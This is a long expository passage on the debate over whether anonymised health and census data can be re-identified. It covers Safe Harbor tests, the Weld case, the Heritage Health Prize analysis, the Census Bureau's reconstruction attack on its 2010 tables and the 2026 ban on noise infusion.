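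El Emam and his co-authors calculated that 23 unpublished attacks with a 10% success rate would significantly lower their overall average, while 65 with a 30% success rate would raise it. They thought it plausible that this many attacks had gone unpublished.

More importantly, they found that only two of the fourteen attacks were on data anonymised to a recognised standard. In one, British researchers matched a sample of census records with a government household survey. They found 219 unique matches, but the review lists only eight as confirmed. The other was the US government's test, and only that one used health data. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was "insufficient to draw conclusions about the efficacy of de-identification methods". They advised data holders to keep anonymising their data and to add contracts that forbid re-identification. They also called for more attacks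 on large databases that met existing standards.

It is reasonable to disregard attacks on badly prepared data. AOL had not treated its users' queries at all, so the identification of Thelma Arnold is weak evidence against careful anonymisation. This argument is weaker for the other famous cases. Massachusetts had followed the best practice of its day, and the standard its file failed to meet did not yet exist. The reviewers observed that Netflix's file would not have satisfied the HIPAA Safe Harbor list because it contained dates, but Narayanan and Shmatikov had shown that an attacker could identify most records without dates.

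The argument also has a logical problem. If lawmakers tighten a standard after an attack, the attacked data will usually fail the new standard. A defender can then dismiss the attack as irrelevant, and can do the same after the next one. Only a new attack on data that meets the current standard can show whether that standard works.

In April 2015, *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added an interest to the review's declaration which had been left out: El Emam was the founder of Privacy Analytics, a company that works on de-identification. According to the full statement, all four authors also did paid or unpaid consulting on de-identification for governments and companies. The omission changes none of the numbers, and the review's conclusion was cautious. The authors' interests matter most for their decision about which data counted as properly anonymised, since the result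 depended on it. Readers can check that decision, because the review gives the criterion and lists how it applied to each attack.

### Two patients in 15,000

In 2010 the office in the US health department (HHS) that oversees health information technology had a team of statisticians try to re-identify patients in records that complied with Safe Harbor. *De-identification of Personal Information*, a report from the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes the test. The team received 15,000 records of Hispanic patients' admissions to one hospital system from 2004 to 2009. For names, it used 30,000 records from InfoUSA, a company that sells consumer data, and estimated from census figures that these covered about 5,000 of the patients.

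Safe Harbor had left the patients' sex, age and first three ZIP digits in the records. The team looked for people who were the only ones with their combination of these fields:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients with a unique combination in the hospital data | 216 |
| People with a unique combination in the InfoUSA data | 84 |
| Combinations that were unique in both | 20 |
| Matches with the same surname, address and telephone number | 2 |

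Two matches out of 15,000 patients is a rate of 0.013%. Even these two may have linked a patient to a relative in the same household, because the team did not compare first names. Assuming an attacker knew more, the team estimated the risk at 0.22%, or about 33 patients.

The 18 wrong matches support the defence as much as the low rate does. All 20 matches looked equally good, so an attacker without the hospital's own files would not have known which two were correct. Other estimates were similarly low. Sweeney herself told a government advisory group in 2007 that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code would single out about 0.04% of Americans, and her Data Privacy Lab used that figure as a benchmark when it assessed riskier prescription data. Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin, a co-author of the 2011 review, estimated between 0.01% and 0.25%, depending on the state.

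These are all estimates for an attacker who uses the same three fields. In her 2015 paper on Washington State's hospital data, Sweeney objected that the government's team had "merely repeated the equivalent of my pre-HIPAA Weld experiment". The team had tried to match people on the birth dates and ZIP codes that she used to find Weld, after the HIPAA rule had coarsened them. Sweeney called the team's experiment "over-fitted", a statistical term for a model that matches the data it was built on too closely to work on new data.

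The test was still worth doing, because it could have shown that the repair had failed. It found that the repair worked, at least for these patients. But it could not reveal weaknesses in fields the team did not try to match on, such as diagnoses and procedures, which hospital records usually contain and Safe Harbor allows.

Security researchers distinguish a fixed test, chosen beforehand, from an *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. An adaptive attacker would have read the list of eighteen identifiers and started with whatever was not on it. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues did roughly this with data from an environmental health study that complied with Safe Harbor. Using both demographic and other fields, they correctly re-identified about 25% of the records in a subset of the data. This result, from part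 of a single study, is weak evidence about the average hospital file, but it shows that data can meet the standard and still expose a large share of some groups of people.

In another example, NIST describes a 2013 study, also co-authored by Malin, of laboratory results from 61,280 patients at Vanderbilt University. Depending on the type of test, four consecutive results singled out between 34% and 100% of the patients. Someone who found a lab report with a name on it could use the numbers to look up the rest of that person's records in an anonymised research database. The researchers' remedy was to add small amounts of noise, which removed the distinctive patterns without significantly changing the results' clinical meaning.

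El Emam's own company, Privacy Analytics, has warned against relying on Safe Harbor for every dataset. It says the original analysis judged the risk to be low for a simple random sample of the US population, and that for other data the risk "can still be very high". Few hospitals have patients who resemble a random sample of the population.

Narayanan and Felten objected more generally to judging a method by whether it resists known attacks. Software engineers call this approach *penetrate and patch*, meaning that they wait for someone to break a system and then fix the hole. Security specialists consider it a poor way to build software, even though users can install the fix. Nobody can fix a dataset that strangers have already downloaded, so a better standard protects only the people in later releases.

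### Was it really the governor?

In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, re-examined the case that had started the debate. He pointed out that the Cambridge voter list covered only about 55% of the city's residents. Weld was the only man on the list with his birth date and ZIP code, but an unregistered man might have shared both.

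Barth-Jones estimated the chance that no other man in Weld's ZIP code shared his date of birth. In the 2000 census, 174 men aged 50 lived there. If the number was the same when Sweeney made her match, the chance was (364/365)^173, or about 62%. With 150 men it would have been about 66%. Barth-Jones concluded that the match with the voter list had roughly a one in three chance of being wrong. In his view, the match was certain because of newspaper reports about Weld's collapse at a graduation ceremony, which gave the hospital, the dates, the tests and the diagnosis.

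He called the underlying mistake the "myth of the perfect population register", because even the Census Bureau finds it very hard to compile a complete list of the population. The 18 false matches in the government's test suggest that the lack of a complete list is a serious obstacle to identifying strangers in bulk.

It was much less of an obstacle in Weld's case. The hospital file contained only one record with his details, so even if a neighbour shared his birthday, the match was wrong only if the neighbour was in the file and Weld was not. But Barth-Jones himself wrote that one could expect to find Weld there, because he was a state employee whose hospital stay was public knowledge. If he was there, the record was his however many neighbours shared his birthday, unless the record contained an error. Even for an attacker who didn't know whether Weld was in the file, Rocher and colleagues'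 estimate of 77% is higher than the odds Barth-Jones allowed.

Praxagora's *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data* includes Sweeney's reply to Barth-Jones. She said she hadn't needed to know anything about Weld's medical history, and that the combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code was unique for most Americans.

In 2014 Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro repeated the objection in *Big Data and Innovation, Setting the Record Straight*, a report subtitled "De-identification Does Work". They added that residents who were not on the voter list had faced "zero risk". Narayanan and Felten replied that an attacker could learn someone's birth date and address elsewhere, for example from Wikipedia if the person was a governor. Barth-Jones had also called the voter list superfluous, but he concluded that Weld was an unusually easy target, while Narayanan and Felten concluded that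 being missing from the list did not protect people whose details were available from another source.

They were partly talking about different attackers. In what NIST calls the "prosecutor scenario", the attacker is looking for one person and knows that this person is in the data. In the "marketer scenario", the attacker wants to identify as many people as possible. Incomplete lists hinder the marketer far more than the prosecutor. Narayanan and Felten complained that Cavoukian and Castro had considered little except large-scale attacks with free public data, and had mostly ignored spouses, neighbours, investigators and companies that trade in personal data.

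Barth-Jones's argument was stronger when applied to the law as it stood in 2012. Under Safe Harbor, Weld's record would have shown only his year of birth, his sex and the first three digits of his ZIP code, 021, which would have matched about 7,300 men in that area. To estimate the risk for the whole country, Barth-Jones started with Sweeney's figure of 0.04%, or one person in 2,500, and lowered it to about one in 3,500 to allow for people who don't register to vote. He compared this to the risk of being affected by a lightning strike. But one in 3,500 would still be about 86,000 people in a country of 300 million, and his estimate, like Sweeney's, covers only those three fields.

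Defenders also had good reason to complain about press reports. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* criticises coverage of Sweeney's work on the Personal Genome Project, including a report that she had "accurately re-identified 84 to 97 percent" of the participants. She had proposed names for only 42% of the volunteers who gave all three fields, and the 97% was the share of those names that were correct.

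### The cost of withholding data

Jane Yakowitz, a law professor at the University of Arizona, argued in *Tragedy of the Data Commons* (2011) that the risk might be worth taking even if it were larger than defenders believed. She warned that society would lose knowledge if exaggerated fears made data holders stop sharing. Barth-Jones, who worked on HIV, feared that without shared data researchers might fail to detect the next epidemic. He compared research on anonymised data to speed limits, because both have surely saved lives, though nobody can name the people saved.

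El Emam and his co-authors described more specific harms. If anonymised data lost its legal status, researchers would often need each patient's consent, which is impractical for old records. People who consent also differ from those who refuse, in income and other ways, so the resulting data would be biased. And if anonymising data no longer brought a legal advantage, holders would have less reason to do it, and more records would circulate with names attached. Breaches could then expose those records. Between September 2009 and the end of 2010, US health organisations reported 252 large data breaches, which exposed the records of 7.8 million patients.

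This last point is perhaps the best argument for anonymisation. It holds even if a skilled attacker can undo the process, because a thief who steals records with names on them doesn't need to re-identify anyone. The argument supports anonymising data that a hospital keeps or shares with a few researchers. It gives much less support to publishing anonymised data, because the hospital could have kept that data to itself.

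Anonymisation can also harm research. Barth-Jones warned that k-anonymity could distort the relationships between variables without researchers noticing, which could lead to bad science and bad policy. He therefore wanted data holders to alter records only as much as the real risk required, which made it more important to estimate that risk correctly.

Sweeney thought that Yakowitz and her main opponent, Paul Ohm, had the same bad influence on research. By Sweeney's account, Yakowitz believed current methods were good enough because no real re-identifications had occurred, while Ohm believed better methods were pointless because useful data could never be anonymous. Neither view gave anyone a reason to adopt improved techniques such as differential privacy. There were also options between releasing data to everyone and locking it away. Washington State, for example, had kept its full hospital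 records available to researchers who passed a review.

### From 0.84% to 12.5%

Cavoukian and Castro cited one dataset as a model of careful anonymisation. In 2011 the Heritage Provider Network, a group of medical practices in southern California, offered $3 million for the best method of predicting which patients would go into hospital. Contestants could download insurance claims for about 145,000 patients. El Emam's team had prepared the data by grouping ages by decade and removing or coarsening other fields until the records met criteria similar to k-anonymity. The team estimated the probability of re-identifying a patient at 0.84%.

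The organisers also asked Arvind Narayanan, who had helped to de-anonymise the Netflix data, to examine the claims as an attacker would. They gave him the data too late for his findings to affect the release. He described his results in *An Adversarial Analysis of the Reidentifiability of the Heritage Health Prize Dataset* (Narayanan, 2011).

El Emam's team had assumed, among other things, that an attacker would not know the order of a patient's medical events, such as whether a heart attack came before a broken arm. Narayanan saw no reason for this assumption, since a friend or an online review might well reveal the order. He assumed instead that the attacker knew the year but not the month of each visit, several of the patient's diagnosis codes, and roughly how many codes the patient had in total.

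Narayanan then calculated how many codes an attacker would need to know to single out a patient. Larger populations require more codes, so for each number of codes he worked out how large a group could be with half its members still unique. He extended the trend to a population of 10 million, to allow for people who might have been in the data but were not. At that size, seven codes were enough to single out about half of the patients who had at least seven. A quarter of all patients had that many, so about 12.5% of all patients could be singled out.

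This is about fifteen times the official estimate. Among 145,000 patients, it means roughly 18,000 people rather than 1,200. Both estimates were for the same dataset with the same anonymisation, and only the assumptions about the attacker differed.

The higher figure isn't a forecast either. Few people know seven of a neighbour's diagnoses, and Narayanan noted that an attacker who already knew a patient's conditions would learn little from finding the record. Such an attacker might still want to cheat in the contest or use the record as a starting point for a larger attack. Narayanan called the exercise "largely meaningless" and did it mainly to show how easily the figure could change.

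He also tested whether the data on doctors could help an attacker identify patients. The file gave every doctor and laboratory a code number, and because there were only about 17,500 of them, it contained much more information about each one than about each patient. Narayanan grouped those that shared patients and found 180 clusters, most of which appeared to be hospitals. At least four had unusually young patients. Only one hospital on a public list of the network's affiliates had a name that suggested it specialised in children, and he was confident that it was one of the four. An attacker who knew which hospital a patient had used could have narrowed the search considerably.

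Nevertheless, Narayanan thought that it was probably not feasible to re-identify the patients on a large scale, because too little outside information about their health was available. In 2014 he wrote that, if the data had to be public, El Emam's team "did the best job of de-identification that one could". This is in tension with his and Felten's statement, in the same paper, that there was no evidence that anonymisation worked in practice. His own analysis was some evidence that it had worked in this case, at least in 2011 and against attackers who wanted to identify many people.

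Narayanan and Felten were right that 0.84% could not serve as an assurance to patients. They argued that such figures are at best weak lower limits on the risk, since outside information tends to become more detailed every year. Such estimates can still help a data holder compare two versions of the same table. Cavoukian and Castro cited Golle's finding that far fewer Americans are unique if their birth dates omit the day. That is a good reason to prefer the coarser version, whatever the exact risk to patients.

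### Newer defences

More recent defenders rely less on anonymisation alone. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, examined doctors' notes and letters, which are much harder to anonymise than tables. They concluded that the risk to patients is very low if the text is anonymised and kept in a secure data environment, where approved researchers can work on it but cannot take it away or bring in other data. They compared this to a reference library, where people can read the books but not borrow them.

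They estimated the risk by multiplying three probabilities. The first is the chance that software misses an identifier, which is 1% to 3% for the best tools. The second is the chance that a reader recognises the missed name as real, which is close to zero if the software has replaced all the other names with realistic false ones. The third is the chance that an attacker gets into the secure environment, which they also put near zero.

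The calculation covers only names and other identifiers that the software missed. Ford and her co-authors acknowledged that a patient's story can also be identifying, for example if the notes mention a release from prison on a particular date, and that nobody can quantify this risk for free text. Wen and Li's experiments with interviews suggest that it can be large, since language models still identified many people after the researchers had masked the names. An attacker would find it hard to run such a model inside a secure environment. The low overall risk therefore depends mostly on controlling access, and Ford and her co-authors advise against relying on anonymisation alone.

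They cited the 2011 review for evidence about attacks on structured health data and repeated its figure of 0.00013 from the government's test. They didn't mention Sweeney's objection to that test, or that the reviewers had found the evidence insufficient. They also said they knew of no case in which sharing health data for research in the UK had led to re-identification or harm. This is somewhat reassuring about Britain's controlled system, but much less so about data that anyone can download.

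Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, wrote that they knew of no standard method for measuring reidentification risk comprehensively. They searched the literature up to November 2024 and found so few attacks on patient data that they had to include attacks on other kinds of data. The research that El Emam and his co-authors called for in 2011 was evidently still scarce.

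Behre and his colleagues proposed a scoring system. A data holder rates factors such as the uniqueness of the records, the outside data available and the attacker's skill, and a table of how these factors affect one another turns the ratings into a total between 28 and 1,670 points. They admitted that the weights were partly subjective, and they had not yet tested whether two people would give the same dataset similar scores. A hospital also can't use the score to work out what share of its patients an attacker could identify. They checked the method on two published attacks that had succeeded, so their evidence also comes from past attacks.

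### Common ground

By the mid-2010s the two sides agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggested. Barth-Jones accepted that deleting names and addresses was not enough and that the Weld case had led to better rules. Cavoukian and Castro conceded that there was no known standard for anonymising location data and that datasets with very many facts about each person might need strict legal agreements. Narayanan and Felten replied that most interesting datasets now had that many facts about each person.

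Nobody prominent on either side claimed that Safe Harbor removed all risk. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Deven McGraw, a senior privacy official at HHS, says that zero risk was never the aim. Sweeney objects in the same article that the regulation doesn't define minimal risk.

Legal controls also had support on both sides. Barth-Jones wanted Congress or regulators to penalise unauthorised re-identification, with an exception for approved research, although Ohm thought nobody could enforce such a ban. Barth-Jones also proposed that HHS regularly update the Safe Harbor list and that experts' approvals of datasets expire, perhaps after three to five years. He thus accepted that data could be safe when a hospital released it and become unsafe later. An expiry date would bind researchers who had signed an agreement but would not affect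 copies already on the open web.

Both Sweeney and El Emam's team thought the existing evidence was poor and wanted more experiments. The remaining dispute was over how to treat data that nobody had yet tried hard to attack. Narayanan and Felten wanted positive evidence that a method would not leak information no matter what an attacker did, and none of the usual methods for health records could provide it. Barth-Jones thought it irrational to give up lifesaving research because of a risk that, under the HIPAA rules, had become almost too small to detect.

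## The US Census Bureau's attack on its own statistics

Before the 2020 census, staff at the US Census Bureau tried to work back from its published 2010 census tables to the individual people in them. Few owners of a safeguard try hard to break it. The Bureau had a strong reason to find out whether this could be done, because federal law makes it a crime to publish census data from which a reader could identify someone's answers. Unlike an outside attacker, the Bureau also held the real answers and could check which guesses were right.

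### Swapped households

In 2010 the Bureau counted 308,745,538 people and published more than 150 billion statistics about them. Many described single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps. About 6.2 million blocks were inhabited, some by only one person.

The main safeguard was *swapping*, which the Bureau had used since 1990. It exchanged the records of some households with those of similar households nearby, concentrating on households that stood out. A reader who thought they had spotted a neighbour in a table might therefore be looking at someone from another block. The Bureau kept the share of swapped households secret, which made it harder for an attacker to judge whether a match was real but also prevented outsiders from judging how much protection swapping gave.

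*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) later gave some idea of the extent of the swapping. After swapping, 96.4% of records still matched the real answers from the same block, compared with 74.0% in blocks with fewer than ten people.

The Bureau thought individual records needed more protection than swapping before they could be published, so it released only a 10% sample, named no area with fewer than 100,000 people, and blurred some of the answers. But it published tables for single blocks with no protection beyond swapping, because a table contains only totals. Statistical agencies had worked this way for half a century, and the main textbooks recommended it.

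### From tables back to people

An invented block with four residents shows what can go wrong. A table of sex by age reveals that they are a boy of 6, a man aged 30 to 34, a woman aged 30 to 34 and a woman aged 70 to 74. Three of them are White and one is Asian. Let a, b, c and d stand for the four people in that order, with 1 for Asian and 0 for White. Four more published counts then become equations:

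| Published count | Equation |
|---|---|
| One resident is Asian | a + b + c + d = 1 |
| One resident aged 18 or over is Asian | b + c + d = 1 |
| One woman is Asian | c + d = 1 |
| One resident aged 30 to 34 is Asian | b + c = 1 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a = 0, and subtracting the third from the second gives b = 0. The fourth then gives c = 1, so d = 0. So the Asian resident is the younger woman, although none of the counts describes her alone. Without the fourth count, an attacker would have had to guess which of the two women was the Asian resident.

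Abowd and his co-authors, who all worked for the Bureau or its contractors on this project, did the same for the whole country. They used 34 sets of tables, containing about 5 billion statistics, and a commercial program for solving equations in whole numbers. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, three tables were enough to show, without a computer, that the only resident was a White, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, and only one set of 16 records fitted its tables.

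For every block, the team then calculated how much two sets of records could differ and still fit the same tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, they could not differ at all. An attacker could therefore be certain, without seeing any confidential data, that the reconstruction matched the Bureau's swapped records for those blocks. The blocks were mostly small, so they held only 97 million people, or 31% of the population. Across the country, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could be wrong, and the errors could only be in race or ethnicity.

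More tables made the attack stronger. With two fewer sets of tables, the team could be certain about only 83 million people. The Bureau had published 180 sets in all.

These results group ages into bands, which are single years up to 21 and mostly two to five years after that. They also concern the swapped records, not the real answers. When the team compared the reconstruction with the real answers, 91.9% of records matched on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity. Requiring the exact age reduced this to 46.6%.

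### Adding names

The reconstructed records had no names, so the team tried to add them with a linkage attack. They matched each record's block, sex and age against a list of named people, the kind of list marketing companies sell, and gave each matched person the race and ethnicity in the record. The Bureau counted a link as confirmed if the named person's real census answers agreed with the reconstructed record.

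John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, announced the first results in 2019. The Bureau later repeated the test for an attacker whose list was perfectly accurate, and then refined its methods:

| Version | Attacker's list | Records linked to a name | Confirmed | Share of links that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | Commercial | 139 million | 52 million | 38% |
| 2019 to 2021 | Accurate | 238 million | 179 million | 75% |
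| Abowd and colleagues | Commercial | 166 million | 68 million | 41% |
| Abowd and colleagues | Accurate | 268 million | 209 million | 78% |

The quality of the list mattered more than the refinements. Only 37% of entries in the commercial data matched the census on where a person lived, their sex and their age band. Even if the Bureau had published the real answers, an attacker with that list would have been right only 49% of the time.

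Abowd called the early results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021).

### Better than guessing?

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, thought the results showed very little. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2021), they complained that until April 2021 the only documentation of the attack was tweets and slides, and pointed out that the Bureau had never compared its attack with guessing.

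They tested random guessing themselves. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, then drew more random combinations of age and sex and looked for them in each block. They found a match 52.6% of the time. If a guesser also assumes that everyone has the most common race and ethnicity in their block, that assumption is right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives a 40.9% chance of matching on all four characteristics. At the time, the Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real person exactly, which is not much better than guessing.

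Two other results supported the same conclusion. The Bureau's match rate was highest in large blocks, where a random guess is most likely to fit someone, even though reconstruction should work best in small ones. And when the Bureau tried swapping half of all households, the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. Ruggles and Van Riper concluded that most of the matches must have been coincidences. In blocks with fewer than ten people, however, they found that random guessing got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time. The reconstruction got all the details right for just over 20% of people in those blocks.

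Francis (2022) made a related objection in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*. Anyone can guess that a person belongs to the majority group in their block, and census statistics exist to support such inferences.

Abowd and his co-authors accepted part of this. With the commercial list, guessing that everyone belonged to the majority was right 45.9% of the time, compared with 41.2% for the reconstruction. The first announcement's figure of 52 million people was therefore poor evidence that the census had exposed anyone.

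But they rejected the simulation because it let many guesses match the same real person. Ten guesses of "man aged 40" would all count as correct in a block with one such man. More importantly, they argued that a national average was the wrong test. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White, so anyone can infer that a particular resident is probably White. Like the inference about Alan Turing's height, this one doesn't depend on the person's own data, so it doesn't breach her privacy.

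The team therefore looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the commonest in their block. Within that group, it picked those who were the only person of their sex and age band in the block, and who lived where just one reconstruction was possible. There were 3.4 million of them. With an accurate list, the results were:

| Method | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the 2010 tables | 95.2% |
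| Guess in proportion to the block's population | 20.2% |
| Guess the majority | 2.5% |

Guessing the majority was bound to do badly, since the team had chosen people who were not in it. But these people would have been protected from an attacker who could only guess the majority, and the published tables removed that protection. The attack produced an answer for 2.4 million of the 3.4 million people and was correct for 2.3 million, less than 1% of the population. The paper's summary gives the impression that the 95% success rate applies to all 3.4 million, but it applies only to the 2.4 million. With the commercial list, the attack was correct for 560,000 people.

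Krishnamurty Muralidhar, of the University of Oklahoma, raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022). He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would attach different identities to the records. The Bureau had used just one. He and Josep Domingo-Ferrer repeated the argument in 2023.

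The calculation of how far reconstructions can differ is an answer to much of Muralidhar's argument. If 1,000 blocks each allow two possible sets of records, there are 2^1,000 reconstructions of the whole area, but an attacker who cares about one block has only two to choose from. Most inhabited blocks had only one possible set, apart from exact ages. The argument is stronger for the 69% of the population who live in the other blocks, and for anyone whose exact age matters to the match.

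Ruggles and Van Riper also doubted that anyone would bother with such an attack, because the census asks for little beyond age, sex, race, family relationships and home ownership, and much of that is available elsewhere. Abowd and his co-authors replied that race was only an example, and that the same method might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or an overcrowded flat, though they did not try to reconstruct any of these.

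The dispute also shows a weakness of self-testing. Abowd was the main architect of the system that was to replace swapping, so he had reason to find swapping inadequate, rather than to go easy on it as an owner might. Only the Bureau could check the matches against real answers, and for two years its critics had to argue from summaries. The later paper was much easier to assess because the team had added the comparison with guessing and released its reconstruction programs.

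### Noise in the 2020 census

The Bureau had already announced in 2017 that it would replace swapping with differential privacy, according to *Intervenor defendants opposition to plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2025), a brief in a later lawsuit. For the 2020 census, it added random noise to the figures for areas within states but left the state totals exact, because they determine each state's seats in Congress.

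To find out whether this worked, Abowd and his co-authors applied the 2020 system to the 2010 answers and repeated their attack. They also tried heavier swapping. For the same 3.4 million people, the attacker's accuracy was:

| Protection | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Swap 5% of households | 97.4% |
| Swap 50% of households | 77.9% |
| 2020 system | 21.8% |

The new system reduced the attacker's success to about that of a proportional guess. Swapping half the households protected people much less and made most of the statistics far less accurate. The team had designed the attack for the old tables and did not adapt it to the new system. Differential privacy's guarantee covers other attacks too, but it weakens with less noise, and the Bureau had tuned the system extensively for accuracy.

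The protection made the data less accurate for researchers. Ruggles and Van Riper warned that errors in every figure below state level would make the census much less useful for social, economic and health research. In the Bureau's own test, only 8.0% of the records that the 2020 system produced for blocks with fewer than ten people agreed with the real answers, compared with 74.0% under the 2010 swapping. In blocks of 1,000 or more, 77.0% agreed. Errors in individual records partly cancel when a user adds up many blocks, so figures for cities and counties were much more accurate than those for villages.

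Users also lost some detail. Research Live's *Census Bureau weighs up publishing less granular data* reported a proposal to publish some of the 2020 figures for tracts, which average 4,000 people, instead of for blocks.

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy, but a federal court let it continue. Plaintiffs in Florida brought a second challenge in September 2025, which a court dismissed in February 2026 because they had waited too long. They then filed a new complaint that dropped the objection to differential privacy and challenged the Bureau's methods for filling in missing answers. The court dismissed that complaint in July because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* lists an appeal to the Supreme Court.

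### The ban of June 2026

The Bureau planned to keep adding noise to its statistics for the 2030 census. In 2025 a working group compared ten methods, including suppression, rounding and three kinds of swapping, and chose to add noise with a mathematical privacy guarantee to the population counts of blocks. The Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes that choice, but is now marked "no longer current".

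The Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, had overruled it. The department's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which took effect on 4 June, states that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies". The Bureau must instead make its figures coarser by rounding or grouping them, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The order lists accuracy as a primary objective, does not mention the reconstruction attack, and leaves the confidentiality law in force.

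The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban covers swapping as well as differential privacy. The order therefore rules out the main safeguards of the 2010 and 2020 censuses. It does not affect data the Bureau has already published.

Grouping people does not protect them if a reader can combine the figures for different groups, as in the invented block above. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a protest that many other computer scientists signed, makes the same point with totals for two breweries and two bottling companies. To stop readers from doing this without adding noise, the Bureau has to publish fewer figures.

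The Bureau might have to withhold many of its figures. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, describe the order as a move back towards the Bureau's 1980 standards. Abowd and his co-authors tested the 1980 rules for withholding figures and found that they would remove up to 87.7% of the block tables used for drawing voting districts. Even then, nobody could prove that the remaining tables were safe. Officials need the block tables because districts must have roughly equal populations, and nobody knows where the new boundaries will be when the Bureau publishes its counts.

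At a statisticians' conference in August, the Bureau's leaders assured users that they were not discontinuing any data products, Hart (2026) reported in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*. But they conceded that the ban would make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Small places and small groups are likely to lose the most data, because people in them are at the highest risk of being identified.

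Dwork and her co-signers blame the ban on politics, tracing it to the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025 and to the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought. The Center had objected that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn individuals' citizenship status, even if the census asked about it. Ruggles and Van Riper's argument that census answers are not very sensitive would be much weaker if those answers included citizenship.

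The questions for 2030 may also change. In September 2026 the administration proposed to leave non-citizens without green cards out of a key set of census results and to stop asking about race and ethnicity, as Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reported. If the race question were dropped, an attacker could no longer use the census to learn someone's race, but could still try to work out who lives with whom. Congress has the final say over the census, and a new administration could reverse the plans in 2029.

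In mid-2027, the Bureau plans to release trial data that complies with the ban. Outsiders will be able to use the programs that Abowd and his co-authors published to test whether people's records can be reconstructed from it.

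## What journals, funders, companies and the law rewarded

The Census Bureau's staff published their attack on the 2010 census along with the programs they used. Latanya Sweeney found it much harder to publish the attack that had started the debate. In her paper on Washington State's hospital records, she recalled that more than 20 academic publications had turned down her work on Governor Weld and her related analyses of birth date, sex and ZIP code.

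### More than twenty refusals

Sweeney said the refusals had nothing to do with scientific quality. By her account, computer science publications would not accept a re-identification experiment unless the paper also offered a technical solution. Health-policy journals feared that such papers would make it harder to share data. Funders wanted a promise that the results would probably show no risk, or that some new technology under development would solve every problem. She had carried out other attacks soon after the Weld case, including some on survey and pharmaceutical data, and could not publish those either. Critics could then point to how few attacks had been published and tell the public there was no danger.

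Sweeney's account of the rejections is one participant's testimony, written well over a decade after the Weld case. She does not name the journals or quote their referees, and authors rarely think their rejections were fair. A good referee might also have found a real fault in her estimate that ZIP code, birth date and sex single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later produced a lower estimate.

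Other evidence fits her account, though. Ohm called the 87% estimate a "landmark study", but his footnote shows it was a working paper from her own laboratory. A journal did publish her 2002 paper on k-anonymity, which offered a solution.

Narayanan and Felten wrote in 2014 that only a small fraction of re-identification research was publishable, and that referees regularly rejected attacks for being too simple. They said re-identifying New York's taxi records would make a good homework exercise for undergraduates but was "nowhere near publishable". Ohm cites one unpublished example, a 2001 student paper about identifying people in Chicago's homicide database.

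They complained of referees who wanted technical novelty, whereas Sweeney described editors who feared the consequences of an attack or wanted a remedy for it. Editors and referees could reject a paper for any of these reasons without doubting that the attack worked. Simplicity is a sensible reason for a computer science journal to reject a paper, but a simple attack is worse for the people in the data than a difficult one, because more people can carry it out.

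Researchers could publish an attack if it came with enough new technique. The Netflix paper, which a leading security conference accepted in 2008, contained a new algorithm and a general theorem. Easy attacks are therefore probably underrepresented in the published record, which is a problem for anyone who judges the risk by counting published attacks, as Khaled El Emam's team did when it found only fourteen.

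If computer science publications did require papers to offer a solution, this may also help explain the series of repairs to k-anonymity. A researcher who had found a weakness would have had good reason to add a condition and present the result as an improved rule, because a paper that only reported the weakness would have been harder to publish.

The officials who drafted the health privacy rules paid attention to the Weld case long before journals covered it, so a geneticist or hospital statistician who relied on journals could easily have missed it.

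### The sealed method

In October 1997 the *Southern Illinoisan*, a newspaper in Carbondale, Illinois, asked the state's health department for records of neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer, going back to 1985. It requested the type of cancer, date of diagnosis and ZIP code for each case, but no names. The newspaper argued that the records would show whether the state had cancer clusters. The department refused, and later relied on a state law that protects any "group of facts" that tends to lead to a patient's identity.

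The department asked Sweeney to find out whether these three fields would identify anyone. According to the state supreme court's opinion in *Southern Illinoisan v. The Illinois Department of Public Health* (FindLaw), she used an ordinary laptop, a spreadsheet program and publicly available data, at a cost of about $2,000. She correctly named 18 of the 20 patients the department gave her. For each of the other two, she gave two names, one of which was right.

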